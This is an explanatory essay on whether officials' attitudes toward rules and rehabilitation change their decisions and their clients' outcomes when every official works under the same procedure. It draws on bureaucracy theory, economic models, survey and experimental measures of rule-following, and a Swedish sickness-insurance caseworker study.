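# Officials' attitudes toward rules and their effect on decisions when the procedure is the same for all

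## Why the same procedure can produce different decisions

Public agencies grant benefits, licences and permits, and impose penalties, through officials who decide one case at a time. To treat like cases alike, an agency gives all its officials the same written rules, steps and deadlines, but their decisions can still differ. Researchers in economics, sociology and public administration have long tried to find out how much of the difference comes from what officials think of the rules, the help on offer and their own freedom to decide.

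A hypothetical warehouse worker in Sweden has been on sick leave with a bad back for eleven weeks. Under the rules of 2010, as Granqvist, Hägglund and Jakobsson (2017) describe them in *Caseworkers’ attitudes*, the worker qualifies for benefit during the first 90 days if they can do neither their usual job nor any temporary duties with the employer. From day 91 the benefit continues only if they can do no task at that workplace, and from day 181 their ability to work is judged against every job on the regular labour market. The file could go to either of two caseworkers. The first thinks the rules are fair and that firm checks get people back to work. This caseworker calls the employer in week twelve, learns of a desk job in goods reception, and stops the benefit on day 91. The second has more faith in rehabilitation, meets with the doctor and the employer, and arranges a period of work training.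 The check due by day 90 is not done until day 120, and nobody asks about the desk job before then.

The case is invented, but gaps between officials are well documented. In 1932 criminologists in New Jersey compared judges who were assigned defendants at random. The most severe judge sent 57.7% of convicted defendants to prison and the most lenient 33.6%. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, note that the same study described an experiment in which more than a hundred mathematics teachers marked the same exam paper and gave it scores from 28 to 92. These figures show that people in the same post decide differently, but not whether attitudes are the reason or how the differences affect the people subject to the decisions.

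### What "the same procedure" can mean

"The same procedure" can refer to the text of the rules. In the warehouse worker's case, that means the statute, with its successive tests of working capacity, and the agency's internal guidance. The wording of such texts leaves officials room for interpretation. Bruhn, Thunman and Ekström (2017), in *Swedish Social Insurance Officials Struggling with the Vagueness of the Work Ability Concept*, interviewed officials who investigate claims for sickness compensation, a Swedish benefit for people whose capacity to work is permanently reduced. These claims depend on "work ability", which the law does not define in much detail. An official can measure it against some hypothetical job or against the jobs that employers actually offer, and can consider the diagnosis alone or include the claimant's occupation and circumstances. Adding detail does not always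 help, because the more rules there are, the more often two of them conflict and an official has to decide which one to follow. In the agency's own statistics, outcomes appeared to vary quite widely between units that worked from the same text.

"The same procedure" can also mean the same list of required steps, such as an eligibility check by day 90 and another by day 180. The list specifies what officials must do and when, but much less about how thoroughly they must do it, so a five-minute telephone call and a morning at the workplace can both count as a check.

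Finally, people sometimes use "the same procedure" to mean the steps that officials carry out in practice, which often differ from case to case. Swedish law required the eligibility checks in every case that lasted long enough, but caseworkers completed only about 60–70% of them on time in 2010, according to a government inspection that Granqvist and colleagues cite.

It is easy to confuse these senses when arguing about whether attitudes can matter "when the procedure is fixed". If all officials carried out identical steps and drew identical conclusions from them, attitudes could make no difference by definition. The claim worth testing is that attitudes matter when the text and the list are the same for everyone and only the execution and the judgement vary. A procedure therefore counts as fixed when the same written rules, required steps and deadlines apply to every official who handles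 a type of case. Discretion is the choice between actions that the rules allow or do not effectively prevent. It therefore includes breaches that nobody stops, such as the late check in the warehouse worker's case, which missed a deadline.

### Helping and monitoring

Caseworkers in sickness insurance have two conflicting duties. They must identify and coordinate the support a person needs to return to work, and they must check whether the person still qualifies for benefits. They often do both in a single conversation. One of the standard Swedish tools for assessing the need for rehabilitation is a structured interview about diagnosis, work tasks and ability to work, and the answers also bear on eligibility. A claimant who speaks frankly to get help may therefore give the caseworker grounds to refuse benefits.

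Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, found this double role across public services. Some people see as the welfare state at its most developed what others see as social control at its furthest reach, and officials attract controversy because they provide welfare and exercise control at the same time. Welfare reform kept stalling over whether to relax the scrutiny of applicants, to spare them harassment and save on administration, or to tighten it to prevent abuse. Similar disputes arose over prison policy and school discipline. Where a legislature has not settled the balance, individual officials settle it, and colleagues in the same office may do so differently. Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, lists the enforcer, the caregiver and the indifferent official among the pathologies of frontline work.

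Because officials have two duties, their attitude toward rules (how legitimate, effective or binding they find them) is considered separately from their attitude toward rehabilitation (how well they think support programmes work). A caseworker can believe in both or in neither.

### The impersonal official, the ritualist and the improviser

The German sociologist Max Weber's essay *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968) is the classic statement of the ideal behind the fixed procedure. It describes an administration of trained, appointed officials with defined jurisdictions, written files, a hierarchy through which people can appeal, and general rules that anyone can learn. These officials conduct business by calculable rules and "without regard for persons". Weber wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it removes love, hatred and every other personal and irrational element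 from official work. On this account, a caseworker's opinion of the sickness insurance rules should make no difference to the warehouse worker.

Weber did not think that officials were machines. He mentions the picture of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops a verdict out at the bottom, and notes how angrily people reject it. Some matters need individual treatment, but Weber held that even then an official act rests on reasons that others can debate: either the case falls under a norm, or the official has weighed ends and means. The second kind of reason leaves more room for different decisions than it may seem to, because two conscientious officials who disagree about whether rehabilitation works will weigh the same ends and means differently, and each can give respectable reasons.

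The American sociologist Robert Merton started from the same ideal and asked what sustains it. In an essay first published in 1940 and reprinted in Merton (1957), *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he argued that rules alone do not produce reliable conduct; officials must also feel devoted to their duties and keenly aware of the limits of their authority. To be safe, organisations cultivate these feelings more strongly than the work requires. Officials then become devoted to the rules themselves rather than to their purpose. They treat the rules as absolute and cannot adapt to cases the drafters did not foresee, so the habits that make the office efficient in general make it inefficient in particular instances.

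Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen in 1927, and citizenship required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he travelled on an American-flagged ship, with an American expedition, to a region that the United States had grounds to claim. The bureau explained that counting the base there as American soil would mean meddling in international questions outside its authority.

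So the impersonal official also has an attitude: a strong attachment to rules. Merton attributed it to features of the organisation: promotion by seniority, pensions, and solidarity among colleagues who do not compete with one another. Because these features are much the same for everyone in an office, the theory explains why a whole agency is rigid better than it explains why one official is more rigid than another.

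Lipsky shifted attention from the written rules to officials' workload. Teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, whom Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, have too many cases, too little time and unclear goals. They cope by inventing routines and shortcuts, which, in Lipsky's words, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, if welfare staff deal with the queue in a way that wears people down, the department in effect has a policy of discouraging applicants, even if its written policy doesn't mention one.

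Lipsky also explained why agencies cannot eliminate discretion by writing more rules. Some situations are too complicated for a script, such as a police officer intervening in a fight. In others the public wants a response to the particular person, as when a judge passes sentence or a teacher deals with a struggling child. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that workers can help them. Adding rules can even weaken supervision. Welfare regulations in the United States were so extensive and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic of them, and police officers could not arrest people for every infraction they saw. Managers have few sanctions and must reserve them for a few priorities. Outside those, workers process cases in ways that suit their own preferences.

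Readers of Lipsky can disagree about how much weight those preferences deserve. Chang and Brewer (2022), in *Street-Level bureaucracy in public administration*, a review of 214 articles published between 1980 and 2019, read the early argument as a cautious one, in which discretion comes more from coping with dilemmas than from officials' own values. If so, officials under the same pressure should develop similar shortcuts, and their attitudes would be largely a product of the job. Yet Lipsky also described workers who accept a manager's right to give orders but regard the policy behind the orders as illegitimate, such as teachers assigned to a compensatory programme they do not believe in. Officials who differ over whether a policy is legitimate have a reason to act differently under identical conditions.

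### Why an agency may want biased officials

All three of these writers treat an official's personal leanings as a departure from what the agency wants, but the economist Canice Prendergast argued in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) that agencies do better with biased officials. He argued that a bias towards clients is useful in some jobs and a bias against them is useful in others.

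The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* sets out the argument in full. A social worker or immigration officer earns much the same whether they spend ten minutes or two hours on a file. The agency cannot observe effort, so it has to rely on people who care how cases turn out. In the model, there is an even chance that a client should receive some benefit. The more effort the official puts into investigating, the more likely the finding is to be correct. A refused client may complain, and the agency may then look into the case and reverse a mistake.

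An official who cares about clients will make that effort only if accuracy is good for clients on average. Let β₁ stand for what a deserving client gains from receiving the benefit compared with a refusal, and β₀ for what an undeserving client gains from a correct refusal compared with a mistaken grant. When undeserving people want the benefit too, β₀ is negative. Let ρ₁ be the chance that the agency later corrects a wrong refusal, and ρ₀ the chance that it corrects a wrong grant. Sympathy for clients increases effort when

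β₁(1 − ρ₁) + β₀(1 − ρ₀) > 0

and hostility increases effort when the sum is negative. The correction terms come in because an official's care makes no difference to a mistake that somebody else would have put right.

Patients want heart surgery only if they need it. Both β terms are therefore positive, and the agency should hire the most sympathetic doctor it can find. The draft puts social workers in the same group as these doctors. In tax audits, by contrast, a cheat gains at least as much from escaping an audit as an honest taxpayer does. Taxpayers as a group therefore do not benefit from accurate inspectors, and the most thorough inspector is one who dislikes evaders. The draft explains the suspicious outlook of many police officers in the same way.

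Sickness and welfare benefits lie in between, since nearly everyone would like the money but the needy would like it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deserving claimant gains 10 from the benefit and an undeserving one gains 8. If nobody ever corrects a mistake, the sum is 10 − 8 = 2, and a sympathetic official works harder. Now add an appeals body that reverses half of all wrong refusals, and audits that catch a tenth of wrong grants. The sum becomes 10 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2, and the hostile official works harder. This asymmetry is realistic because people complain about wrong refusals but keep quiet about wrong grants. Oddly, the case for officials who take their clients' side therefore weakens as clients get better at having mistakes against them overturned. By the draft's reasoning, sympathy is less necessary in benefit and immigration officers than in doctors, whose patients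 can seldom tell whether a diagnosis is right.

In Prendergast's model, bias affects how hard an official looks for evidence but cannot change the conclusion, because he assumes that the agency can see whatever the official finds. This limits how well the model applies to the warehouse worker, since a caseworker who writes up a thin file alone has more latitude. The evidence also supports the model only loosely. The draft draws on older studies of the professions, including a survey in which 83% of social workers rated service to clients as important and only 9% said the same of obligations to taxpayers or help to the public in general. That result fits the model, but it would also fit the simpler idea that people who like helping become social workers.

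The model is most useful for explaining why officials within one agency might differ. An agency usually cannot tell what applicants' preferences are, so it depends on who chooses to apply. If opinions are far enough apart, the people the agency most wants and those it least wants both apply, while those in the middle go elsewhere. Someone who thinks a restrictive benefit policy is cruel may take the job to soften it. Both of the warehouse worker's caseworkers could have joined out of conviction.

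### From attitude to action, and from action to outcome

An official's attitude can affect a client only through what the official does. The attitude must first change an action, such as when the official carries out a check, whether they call a meeting or what they decide. That action must then change what happens to the client. Evidence for one of these links does not establish the other, and researchers have studied them very unevenly. In Chang and Brewer's review, discretion made up 50.7% of the outcomes that articles examined, while programme effectiveness or performance made up 4.8%.

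A threshold is a simple way to model how attitudes affect decisions. Chyn and colleagues model a bail judge who detains a defendant when the probability of misconduct exceeds a cut-off, which depends on how bad the judge considers each kind of mistake. The same reasoning applies to benefits. Suppose an official estimates from the evidence the probability that a claimant really cannot work. If G is how bad the official thinks a wrong grant is, and R is how bad a wrong refusal is, the sensible rule is to refuse whenever that probability is below G / (G + R). An official who considers both mistakes equally bad refuses below 50%. One who weighs them 11 to 9, with the wrong grant as the worse, refuses below 55%, and one with the opposite weights refuses below 45%, so a fairly mild difference in attitude moves the cut-off by ten percentage points.

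Now give each of these two officials the same 1,000 cases, with evidence scores spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Evidence score | Cases | Strict official | Lenient official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 450 | refuses | refuses |
| 45 to just under 55 | 100 | refuses | grants |
| 55 and above | 450 | grants | grants |

Suppose two officials follow the same procedure on the same 1,000 cases, agreeing on 900 and differing on 100 borderline ones. If a refusal changes what later happens to 30% of the people in those 100 cases, such as whether they are back at work six months later, the choice of official changes the outcome for 30 people, or 3% of all cases.

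A 3% difference is modest across the whole caseload, and a small study could easily miss it. But for a claimant with a score of 50, there is a three-in-ten chance that the outcome depends on which official gets the file. The 3% figure also holds only if refusals all push in the same direction. If 20 of the 30 people go back to work because of the refusal and the other 10 lose a job they would have kept, the two caseloads differ by only 10 people in 1,000 on average, even though the outcome changed for all 30.

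The gap may not come entirely from attitudes. In the model of Chyn and colleagues, judges may also differ in what information they have and how well they draw it out, so an official who never hears about the desk job will look lenient without having a lenient attitude. If attitudes accounted for half of the ten-point gap between the two thresholds, their share of the final effect would be 1.5% of cases.

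Officials' attitudes would not affect decisions if there were no borderline cases. If 500 claimants scored below 40 and the other 500 above 60, the two officials would decide all 1,000 cases alike, whatever they thought of the rules. Close monitoring would also remove the effect. A supervisor who reread every file in the middle band and applied a single cut-off would replace two thresholds with one, though the supervisor's own attitude would then decide those 100 cases. Such monitoring is expensive, and agencies more often check whether a step was taken on time, which makes officials more consistent in taking the step but not in their judgements. The effect on clients also disappears if the action makes no difference to when they return to work. A worker who was about to return that week anyway would lose only a few days of benefit. In that situation the officials would still disagree on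 100 decisions, so a study of decisions alone would find a sizeable effect of attitudes, while a study of people's working lives would find none.

### Comparing officials fairly

An official's refusal rate is a poor measure of strictness on its own because it also depends on the cases the official receives. Suppose two officials both refuse claimants who score below 50, but one receives cases with scores spread evenly from 0 to 80 and the other receives cases spread evenly from 20 to 100. The first refuses 62.5% of claimants and the second 37.5%. This gap is wider than the one between the strict and the lenient official, even though these two have the same attitude. Studies that compare officials therefore need comparable caseloads. The surest way to get them is to assign cases by chance, using lots, turns or claimants' dates of birth. Otherwise, researchers compare officials within the same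 office and adjust for the recorded details of each case, which assumes that the records omit nothing important.

Comparing refused claimants with accepted ones is also misleading, because refused claimants tend to be healthier, so more of them would have gone back to work anyway. In *Leniency Designs*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) use patents to illustrate the problem. Start-ups that win a patent go on to file more applications than those that fail, but they may simply have had better scientists from the beginning. If a coin flip assigned each application to a tough or a lenient examiner, the quality of a firm's scientists would not affect which examiner it got. If firms assigned to the lenient examiner then filed more applications later, the extra patents they won must be the cause, as long as the examiner affected the firm in no other way.

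The coin flip here is an instrumental variable, something that shifts the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose chance divides the claimants between the strict official, who refuses 55% of them, and the lenient one, who refuses 45%. Six months later, 43% of the strict official's claimants are back at work, against 40% of the lenient official's. Dividing the 3-point difference in outcomes by the 10-point difference in refusals gives 0.3, which matches the 30% effect of a refusal in the worked example. The estimate applies to the people in the middle band, whose decision depended on who got the file, and not to the 900 clear cases. With many officials, researchers use each one's leniency in place of the coin. They calculate it from that official's other cases, because including the decision under study would bring back some of the bias they are trying to remove.

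The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the strict official would refuse everyone the lenient one would refuse, and some others. This is always true if the two apply different cut-offs on a single scale. It fails if one official is hard on back pain and the other on depression, and two such officials could have equal refusal rates while disagreeing about many people. The second assumption, which is more troublesome for caseworkers, is that the official affects the client only through the decision in question. Chyn and colleagues give the example of judges who rule on detention and also on whether the defendant gets a court-appointed lawyer. A caseworker with a double role affects the client in far more ways. One who refuses more often may also hold fewer meetings, call employers sooner and arrange less training, so the outcomes reflect the whole way the case was handled.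 The comparison still shows that it mattered which official had the case, but researchers can no longer attribute the difference to refusals.

The method also can't show whether the strict official is strict out of conviction. To learn that, researchers have to ask officials what they think and compare their answers with what they do.

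## How attitudes toward rules are measured

Swedish sickness insurance required an eligibility check by day 90. A caseworker may believe that the legislature had the right to impose the check, that it gets people back to work, or that caseworkers must carry it out, without believing the other two. One caseworker may think the check is legitimate but useless and do it anyway, while another thinks it works but skips it in a busy week. Measures of attitudes toward rules often combine these three beliefs into one score, which makes it hard to tell why an official with a given score acts as they do.

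Research on obedience to the law has had the same problem. *The obligation to obey the law* (van Rooij, Fine and colleagues, 2024) recounts that many scholars used legitimacy and felt obligation interchangeably and only recently began to measure them separately. Some now see obligation as a result of legitimacy rather than a part of it. A sense of obligation can also come from powerlessness, which the criminologists Bottoms and Tankebe called "dull compulsion". A caseworker who does a required check only because a supervisor reads the monthly statistics may stop doing it if the supervisor stops reading them.

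Obligation can also make the other two beliefs irrelevant. Hoeft and colleagues (2025) discuss the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that without legal norms people may weigh all the reasons for and against an action, much as economists suppose, but that a norm they accept as binding replaces this weighing. A caseworker who feels bound by the day-90 check would then do it even if she doubted that it works, while one who does not feel bound could skip it because of that doubt.

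### Questionnaires about rules

Public administration scholars began with Merton's idea of the rule-bound official. In *Organizational Rules and the Bureaucratic Personality*, Bozeman and Rainey (1998) tested two explanations of why some officials want more rules. One, from Merton and the organisation theorist Victor Thompson, is that the wish comes from the official's character. The other is that some organisations need more rules, so even a flexible person in a chaotic office might ask for them. A survey answer in favour of rules does not by itself show which explanation applies.

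In *The Unbureaucratic Personality* (2007), DeHart-Davis cited that article as part of the evidence that rigid bureaucrats are uncommon, and studied people who bend rules instead. All employees of four cities in the American Midwest received a questionnaire, and 645 (49%) returned it. They rated their agreement with statements such as "Even if I dislike a rule, I usually obey it" and "If I think a rule is pointless, I will find a way around it" from 0 to 3. Higher totals meant more willingness to bend rules, and the average was 12 on a scale from 0 to 27. That range fits the nine statements DeHart-Davis describes, although the accepted manuscript lists twelve.

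People with different beliefs can get the same total. One statement is that following rules is a matter of personal principle, and another is that the city would work better if employees followed all of its rules. Suppose a caseworker strongly agrees with the first and strongly disagrees with the second. Higher scores mean a greater tendency to bend rules, so these answers give 0 + 3 = 3 points. A colleague with the opposite answers gets 3 + 0 = 3. The caseworker will probably do a check they consider useless, while the colleague may skip one they consider useful.

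Answers from staff of the Belgian justice ministry suggest that this is a practical problem. The questionnaire they answered included close translations of several of the same statements. A factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, split the statements on rules into as many as four groups, according to *Appendix I. Factor analyses for the ECQ*.

In DeHart-Davis's survey, the best predictor of willingness to bend rules was nonconformity, measured by whether employees described themselves as inclined to argue, question authority and rebel. Employees who saw more red tape in their city were also somewhat more willing to bend rules. But employees reported both the red tape and their willingness on the same form, and someone who dislikes rules will probably call more of them red tape, so the survey cannot show that bad rules cause rule-bending. Employees who were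 more committed to public service were, if anything, slightly less willing to bend rules, although DeHart-Davis had expected the reverse.

The Rule Orientation scale, which Fine and colleagues introduced in *Rule orientation and behavior* (2016), comes closer to measuring obligation alone. Its twelve items each complete the sentence "It is acceptable to break a legal rule if…" with a different reason. The reasons include that the rule is against your moral principles, that nobody enforces it, that most of your colleagues or friends break it too, and that it was made without representing your interests. People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Researchers subtract each rating from 8 and average the results, so a high score means that the person feels bound by legal rules even when there are excuses for breaking them.

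Van Rooij and colleagues gave the scale to 716 law students in Israel, China, the Netherlands and the United States, who averaged 4.48. Although the four legal systems are very different, country accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores. Students who were more willing to excuse wrongdoing in general tended to score lower (r = −0.36). The study used convenience samples, but its results fit the idea that people under the same law differ in how binding they find it.

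The scale has two gaps when used to study officials. None of the twelve endings is about a rule that fails to achieve its purpose, which is the doubt a caseworker might have about the day-90 check. The items also address people who must obey a rule themselves, not people who apply it to others. One ending is that obeying is very expensive for you, but when a caseworker applies a benefit rule, the client loses the money. Linked surveys of caseworkers in Sweden and Denmark have used their own measures, including a three-item index of attitudes toward rules in the Swedish sickness insurance study.

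### Questionnaires about clients

Officials may also bend or enforce a rule because of what they think of the people it applies to. Keulemans and Van de Walle (2020), in *Street-level bureaucrats’ attitude towards clients*, surveyed tax auditors in the Netherlands and Belgium and analysed answers from 1,245 of them. Their questionnaire covers the traits auditors attribute to clients (cognitive), the feelings clients provoke (affective), and what auditors have voluntarily done for or to clients in the past (behavioural). Auditors answer on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). For example, Dutch auditors rated how often clients made them feel nervous or upset. Positive and negative feelings are scored separately, so each auditor has four scores.

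It was sensible to score auditors' opinions of their clients separately from their feelings toward them, because a combined score would have measured a "pro-client attitude" that few auditors had. In both countries, auditors who thought better of their clients reported slightly *fewer* positive feelings toward them (correlations of −0.11 in the Netherlands and −0.22 in Belgium). An auditor may believe that most businesses are honest and still not enjoy visiting them.

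### Paying to follow a pointless rule

Economists have tried to avoid the problems of questionnaires by observing whether people follow a rule when doing so costs them money. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) had participants guide a figure past a series of red traffic lights and told them to wait at each one until it turned green. Every second of waiting cost the participants money and benefited no one. About 62.5% complied.

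*A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) replaces the traffic lights with balls and buckets, because traffic habits differ between countries. Participants earn 10 cents for each ball they put in the yellow bucket and 5 cents for each ball in the blue bucket. The instructions say that "the rule is to put the balls into the blue bucket". With 100 balls, a participant earns $5 by obeying completely and $10 by ignoring the rule. The score is the share of balls in the blue bucket. Among 1,090 people in five countries, many put every ball in the blue bucket and many others put none there.

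A short model shows what the score is supposed to capture. Let *x* be the share of balls in the yellow bucket, and measure money so that moving every ball from blue to yellow is worth 1. The person's satisfaction is

U(x) = x + φ·g(x)

where g(x) is how appropriate people in general consider the choice, from 1 (very appropriate) to −1 (very inappropriate), and φ is how much this person cares. People keep moving balls to yellow until the extra money no longer makes up for the extra breach, which happens when 1 = −φ·g′(x). Suppose, purely for illustration, that g(x) = 1 − 2x². Then x = 1/(4φ). Someone with φ = 0.5 puts half the balls in yellow, and someone with φ = 1 puts in a quarter. The researcher observes *x* and works back to φ.

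The score for obligation works only if people agree on what is appropriate and differ only in how much they care about it. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov checked this by asking participants to judge different ways of dividing money with a stranger. Rule-followers and rule-breakers agreed that an equal split was best, but rule-breakers condemned selfish splits less strongly. The score therefore also reflects some disagreement about the norm.

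Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran the largest set of these experiments, with 14,034 participants. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a single red light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 units, worth $1 in total, and lost one unit per second. The light turned green after 12 seconds, and the instructions stated both that the rule was to wait and that moving fast earned the most. Nobody was watching, and jumping the light hurt no one. Even so, 70% waited, giving up about half of what they could have earned. The share fell to 58% when participants first had to answer questions about the payoffs, so some participants probably waited out of inattention. It was 60% in a version with no traffic light.

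To find out how much of this compliance came from respect for the rule, the researchers asked other participants what they would do if different shares of people followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. The researchers classified those who would obey in every case as unconditional rule-followers. Later experiments added consequences one at a time.

| What happened after a breach | Share who followed the rule | Share who would follow it unconditionally |
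|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 27% |
| A charity lost a $1 donation | 61% | 39% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | 41% |
| The same, but with a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% | 57% |

In the first row, respect for the rule can by itself explain only about half of the obedience. Many of the other participants obeyed because they expected others to obey or to disapprove of a breach. In the lower rows, the unconditional share also includes people who want to protect the donation or fear the penalty, so it does not measure respect alone.

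The task isolates obligation well because the rule has no purpose for participants to believe in, which also means the task leaves out much of a caseworker's situation. The donation gave participants an extra reason to obey, whereas a caseworker may have to choose between following a rule and sparing a client harm.

### Inferring an attitude from conduct

A third approach uses case records instead of questions or games. A researcher calculates how often each caseworker imposes sanctions or refers clients to programmes, compares the rates of colleagues with similar cases, and labels the caseworkers restrictive or supportive. Suppose a caseworker has imposed 24 sanctions in 200 cases, a rate of 12%, in an office that averages 8%. For any one of the sanctioned clients, the rate in the caseworker's other cases is 23/199, or 11.6%.

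Estimating such rates reliably takes many cases. With only 50 cases, a caseworker whose true rate is 8% will impose four sanctions on average. The actual number will fall between two and six about four times in five, so the observed rate could easily be 4% or 12%. A researcher who ignored this chance variation would conclude that some caseworkers were stricter than others, even if they all had the same true rate.

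Even a precise rate measures only conduct, and the same conduct can come from different attitudes. A caseworker may sanction clients often because they believe sanctions get people into work, because they fear an audit, or because they have no time to ring clients who miss appointments. DeHart-Davis's interviews with city employees include several breaches that would look alike in a record. A foreman filled potholes in streets the city was not supposed to maintain, because he wanted the town to look better. A parks supervisor tracked staff's time off unofficially because he found the official procedure useless, and a technician drove without a seat belt because he was tired of reminders.

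Colleagues' behaviour can also affect whether people follow rules. In one of Gächter and colleagues' experiments, 77% of participants followed the rule on their second attempt when they were alone, but only 55% did after watching six others break it. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, also found that examples of rule-breaking led to more of it. A caseworker's late checks may therefore reflect the office's habits.

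Inferring attitudes from behaviour can also be circular. If caseworkers are classed as "strict" because they have a high sanction rate, then strict caseworkers sanction more by definition, and the finding explains nothing. Keulemans and Van de Walle therefore distinguish behaviour that indicates an attitude from behaviour that results from it. A researcher can use past sanctions to describe a caseworker's style and then study what happens to later clients. But to claim that an attitude caused the style, the researcher needs a measure of the attitude that is not based on the sanctions.

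### Candour, experience and timing

Officials have reasons not to tell a researcher that they break rules. DeHart-Davis held interviews away from employees' worksites and promised confidentiality, but admissions of rule-bending were less common than statements of respect for rules. For the survey, employees mailed unsigned forms directly to the university and returned a numbered postcard separately, so that DeHart-Davis could track who had replied. The anonymity should have made the answers franker, but half of the employees did not reply, and their views may have differed from those of the employees who did.

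Participants in the experiments lose real money by obeying the rule, so they cannot appear compliant without giving something up. They may still obey to please the experimenter. Gächter and colleagues accept this and argue that it is part of what they study, since a rule is by nature a demand from someone. That is reasonable for an agency's rules too, but a participant who gives up less than a dollar in a task lasting seconds faces much less pressure than a caseworker with a backlog.

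Another difficulty is that the work may shape the attitude. The sociologist Peter Blau reported in 1960 that longer-serving officials were generally less considerate toward clients, and that newcomers felt pressure to talk like them. Later surveys found little relation between length of service and attitude. Among the tax auditors, those who had served longer had a slightly less favourable view of clients in the Netherlands, but there was no clear difference in Belgium. City employees' willingness to bend rules also showed no detectable difference by length of service. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether officials' attitudes changed or whether officials with certain attitudes were more likely to stay.

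A better test is to follow recruits over time, as Zachary Oberfield did with police officers for ten years. Keulemans and Van de Walle take his results to suggest that the organisation hardly changed the attitudes recruits arrived with. People also seem fairly consistent in the laboratory. When researchers gave the same participants the balls-and-buckets task twice, a month apart, 61% of choices followed the rule the first time and 62% the second, and individuals tended to behave as they had before.

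The timing of the questions also matters because, according to a psychological theory that Keulemans and Van de Walle draw on, people partly infer their attitudes from what they have already done. A caseworker who has sent many clients to work training may conclude that they believe in it. Good results can also strengthen belief. If clients happen to recover quickly, their caseworker may credit the programme. A researcher who surveys caseworkers afterwards will then find that belief in the programme goes with good outcomes, even if the belief did not influence those outcomes. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's study, rule-breakers took a milder view of selfishness, perhaps because they too fitted their opinions to their conduct. Asking officials before they receive the cases under study ensures that those cases have not shaped their answers, though earlier cases may have.

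### How well the measures predict conduct

Most checks of the questionnaires have compared respondents' answers with other answers they gave. Fine and colleagues found that people with low Rule Orientation scores were more inclined to commit minor offences in hypothetical situations and to pirate digital material, whether or not there was an explicit threat of punishment. *Some rules should be broken* (2023), which describes a scale for the belief that some rules deserve breaking, also used hypothetical behaviour, in a survey of 291 workers. Someone who wants to appear law-abiding can do so on both the attitude and the behaviour questions, which makes the two sets of answers agree more than they should.

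Researchers have tested the experimental tasks more strictly, by comparing one real choice with another. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov compared the share of balls people put in the blue bucket with how much they gave a stranger when they could have kept everything. The correlation was 0.31 across 180 people in three countries, but it ranged from 0.51 in the United States to 0.06 in Canada. In their earlier experiments, groups made up of the people who had waited longest at the traffic lights kept contributing to a common fund, while cooperation in groups of rule-breakers collapsed. In mixed groups, a person's score did not predict their contribution. If rule-followers cooperate only while others do, as the researchers argue, the same attitude will lead to different conduct in different offices.

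There is less evidence on officials themselves. Keulemans and Van de Walle cite a 1975 study by Naomi Kroeger in which client-oriented officials granted more benefits than agency-oriented ones. But in their own survey, auditors' opinions of clients were almost unrelated to how they said they treated them (correlations of 0.10 in the Netherlands and −0.03 in Belgium). The Dutch figure means that an auditor whose opinion of clients is one standard deviation above average would report helpful behaviour only about a tenth of a point higher on the seven-point scale.

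Random error in the answers explains little of this weakness. Such error pulls a correlation toward zero, and researchers can correct for it by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. For the Dutch auditors, the reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so the correction raises the correlation from 0.10 to about 0.13 (0.10 / √(0.73 × 0.79)). Feelings correlated somewhat more strongly with behaviour than beliefs did. The correlation between positive feelings and helpful behaviour was 0.23 in the Netherlands and 0.11 in Belgium.

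That survey still relied on the auditors' own accounts of their helpful behaviour. Comparing attitudes with actual decisions requires case records that can be linked to each official's answers. DeHart-Davis's city employees could admit to bending rules because nobody could trace the forms back to them, but this also meant that nobody could check their answers against their work. To make that link, researchers have to know who gave which answers, and officials have to trust the researchers not to tell their employer.

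## The Swedish sickness insurance study

Granqvist and colleagues made this link for sickness insurance in Sweden by matching the answers of 776 caseworkers to the records of 65,162 sick-leave spells. They examined whether people returned to work sooner when their caseworker thought well of the rules or of rehabilitation. The few earlier studies of how caseworkers affect their clients' outcomes, such as those on Swiss caseworkers, dealt with unemployment. The Swedish study is the most direct test of attitudes under a fixed procedure, because it measures attitudes separately from conduct and covers both what caseworkers did and what happened to their clients.

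### The caseworkers and their cases

In 2010 Swedish employers covered the first two weeks of an employee's sick leave. The Social Insurance Agency then paid 80% of lost earnings, up to a cap, for at most two and a half years. One part of the agency assessed the first medical certificate. If it expected the absence to last more than a few weeks, it handed the case to a personal caseworker, who kept it until it closed.

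This caseworker had to do the eligibility checks by day 90 and day 180 but could do both earlier. The caseworker also had two ways to assess whether someone needed rehabilitation. One was a structured interview about diagnosis and work tasks, called Sassam after its Swedish abbreviation, with only the caseworker and the person on sick leave. The other was an assessment meeting with at least one other party, usually the doctor or the employer, to discuss a return to the old job or a temporary one and any suitable programme. People who missed either one could lose their benefit, but caseworkers had considerable freedom to decide whether and when to hold them. Local offices also set targets, typically for the share of cases in which caseworkers had investigated entitlement or the need for rehabilitation by a certain point.

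A fair comparison of caseworkers depends on how offices distributed the cases. In a 2010 survey, local offices reported that they considered employment status, the employer's sector and each caseworker's caseload. More than half also used the claimant's day of birth within the month, at least within some groups, which is close to random assignment. No office reported assigning cases by health or by how long the absence was likely to last. Claimants looked similar across caseworkers. Those whose caseworker had above-median faith in rehabilitation had spent 342 days on sickness benefit since 2000, compared with 334 for the others. Caseworkers who favoured the rules had slightly fewer claimants from the private sector (44% against 47%), which is consistent with offices sorting cases by sector, and the researchers adjusted for this.

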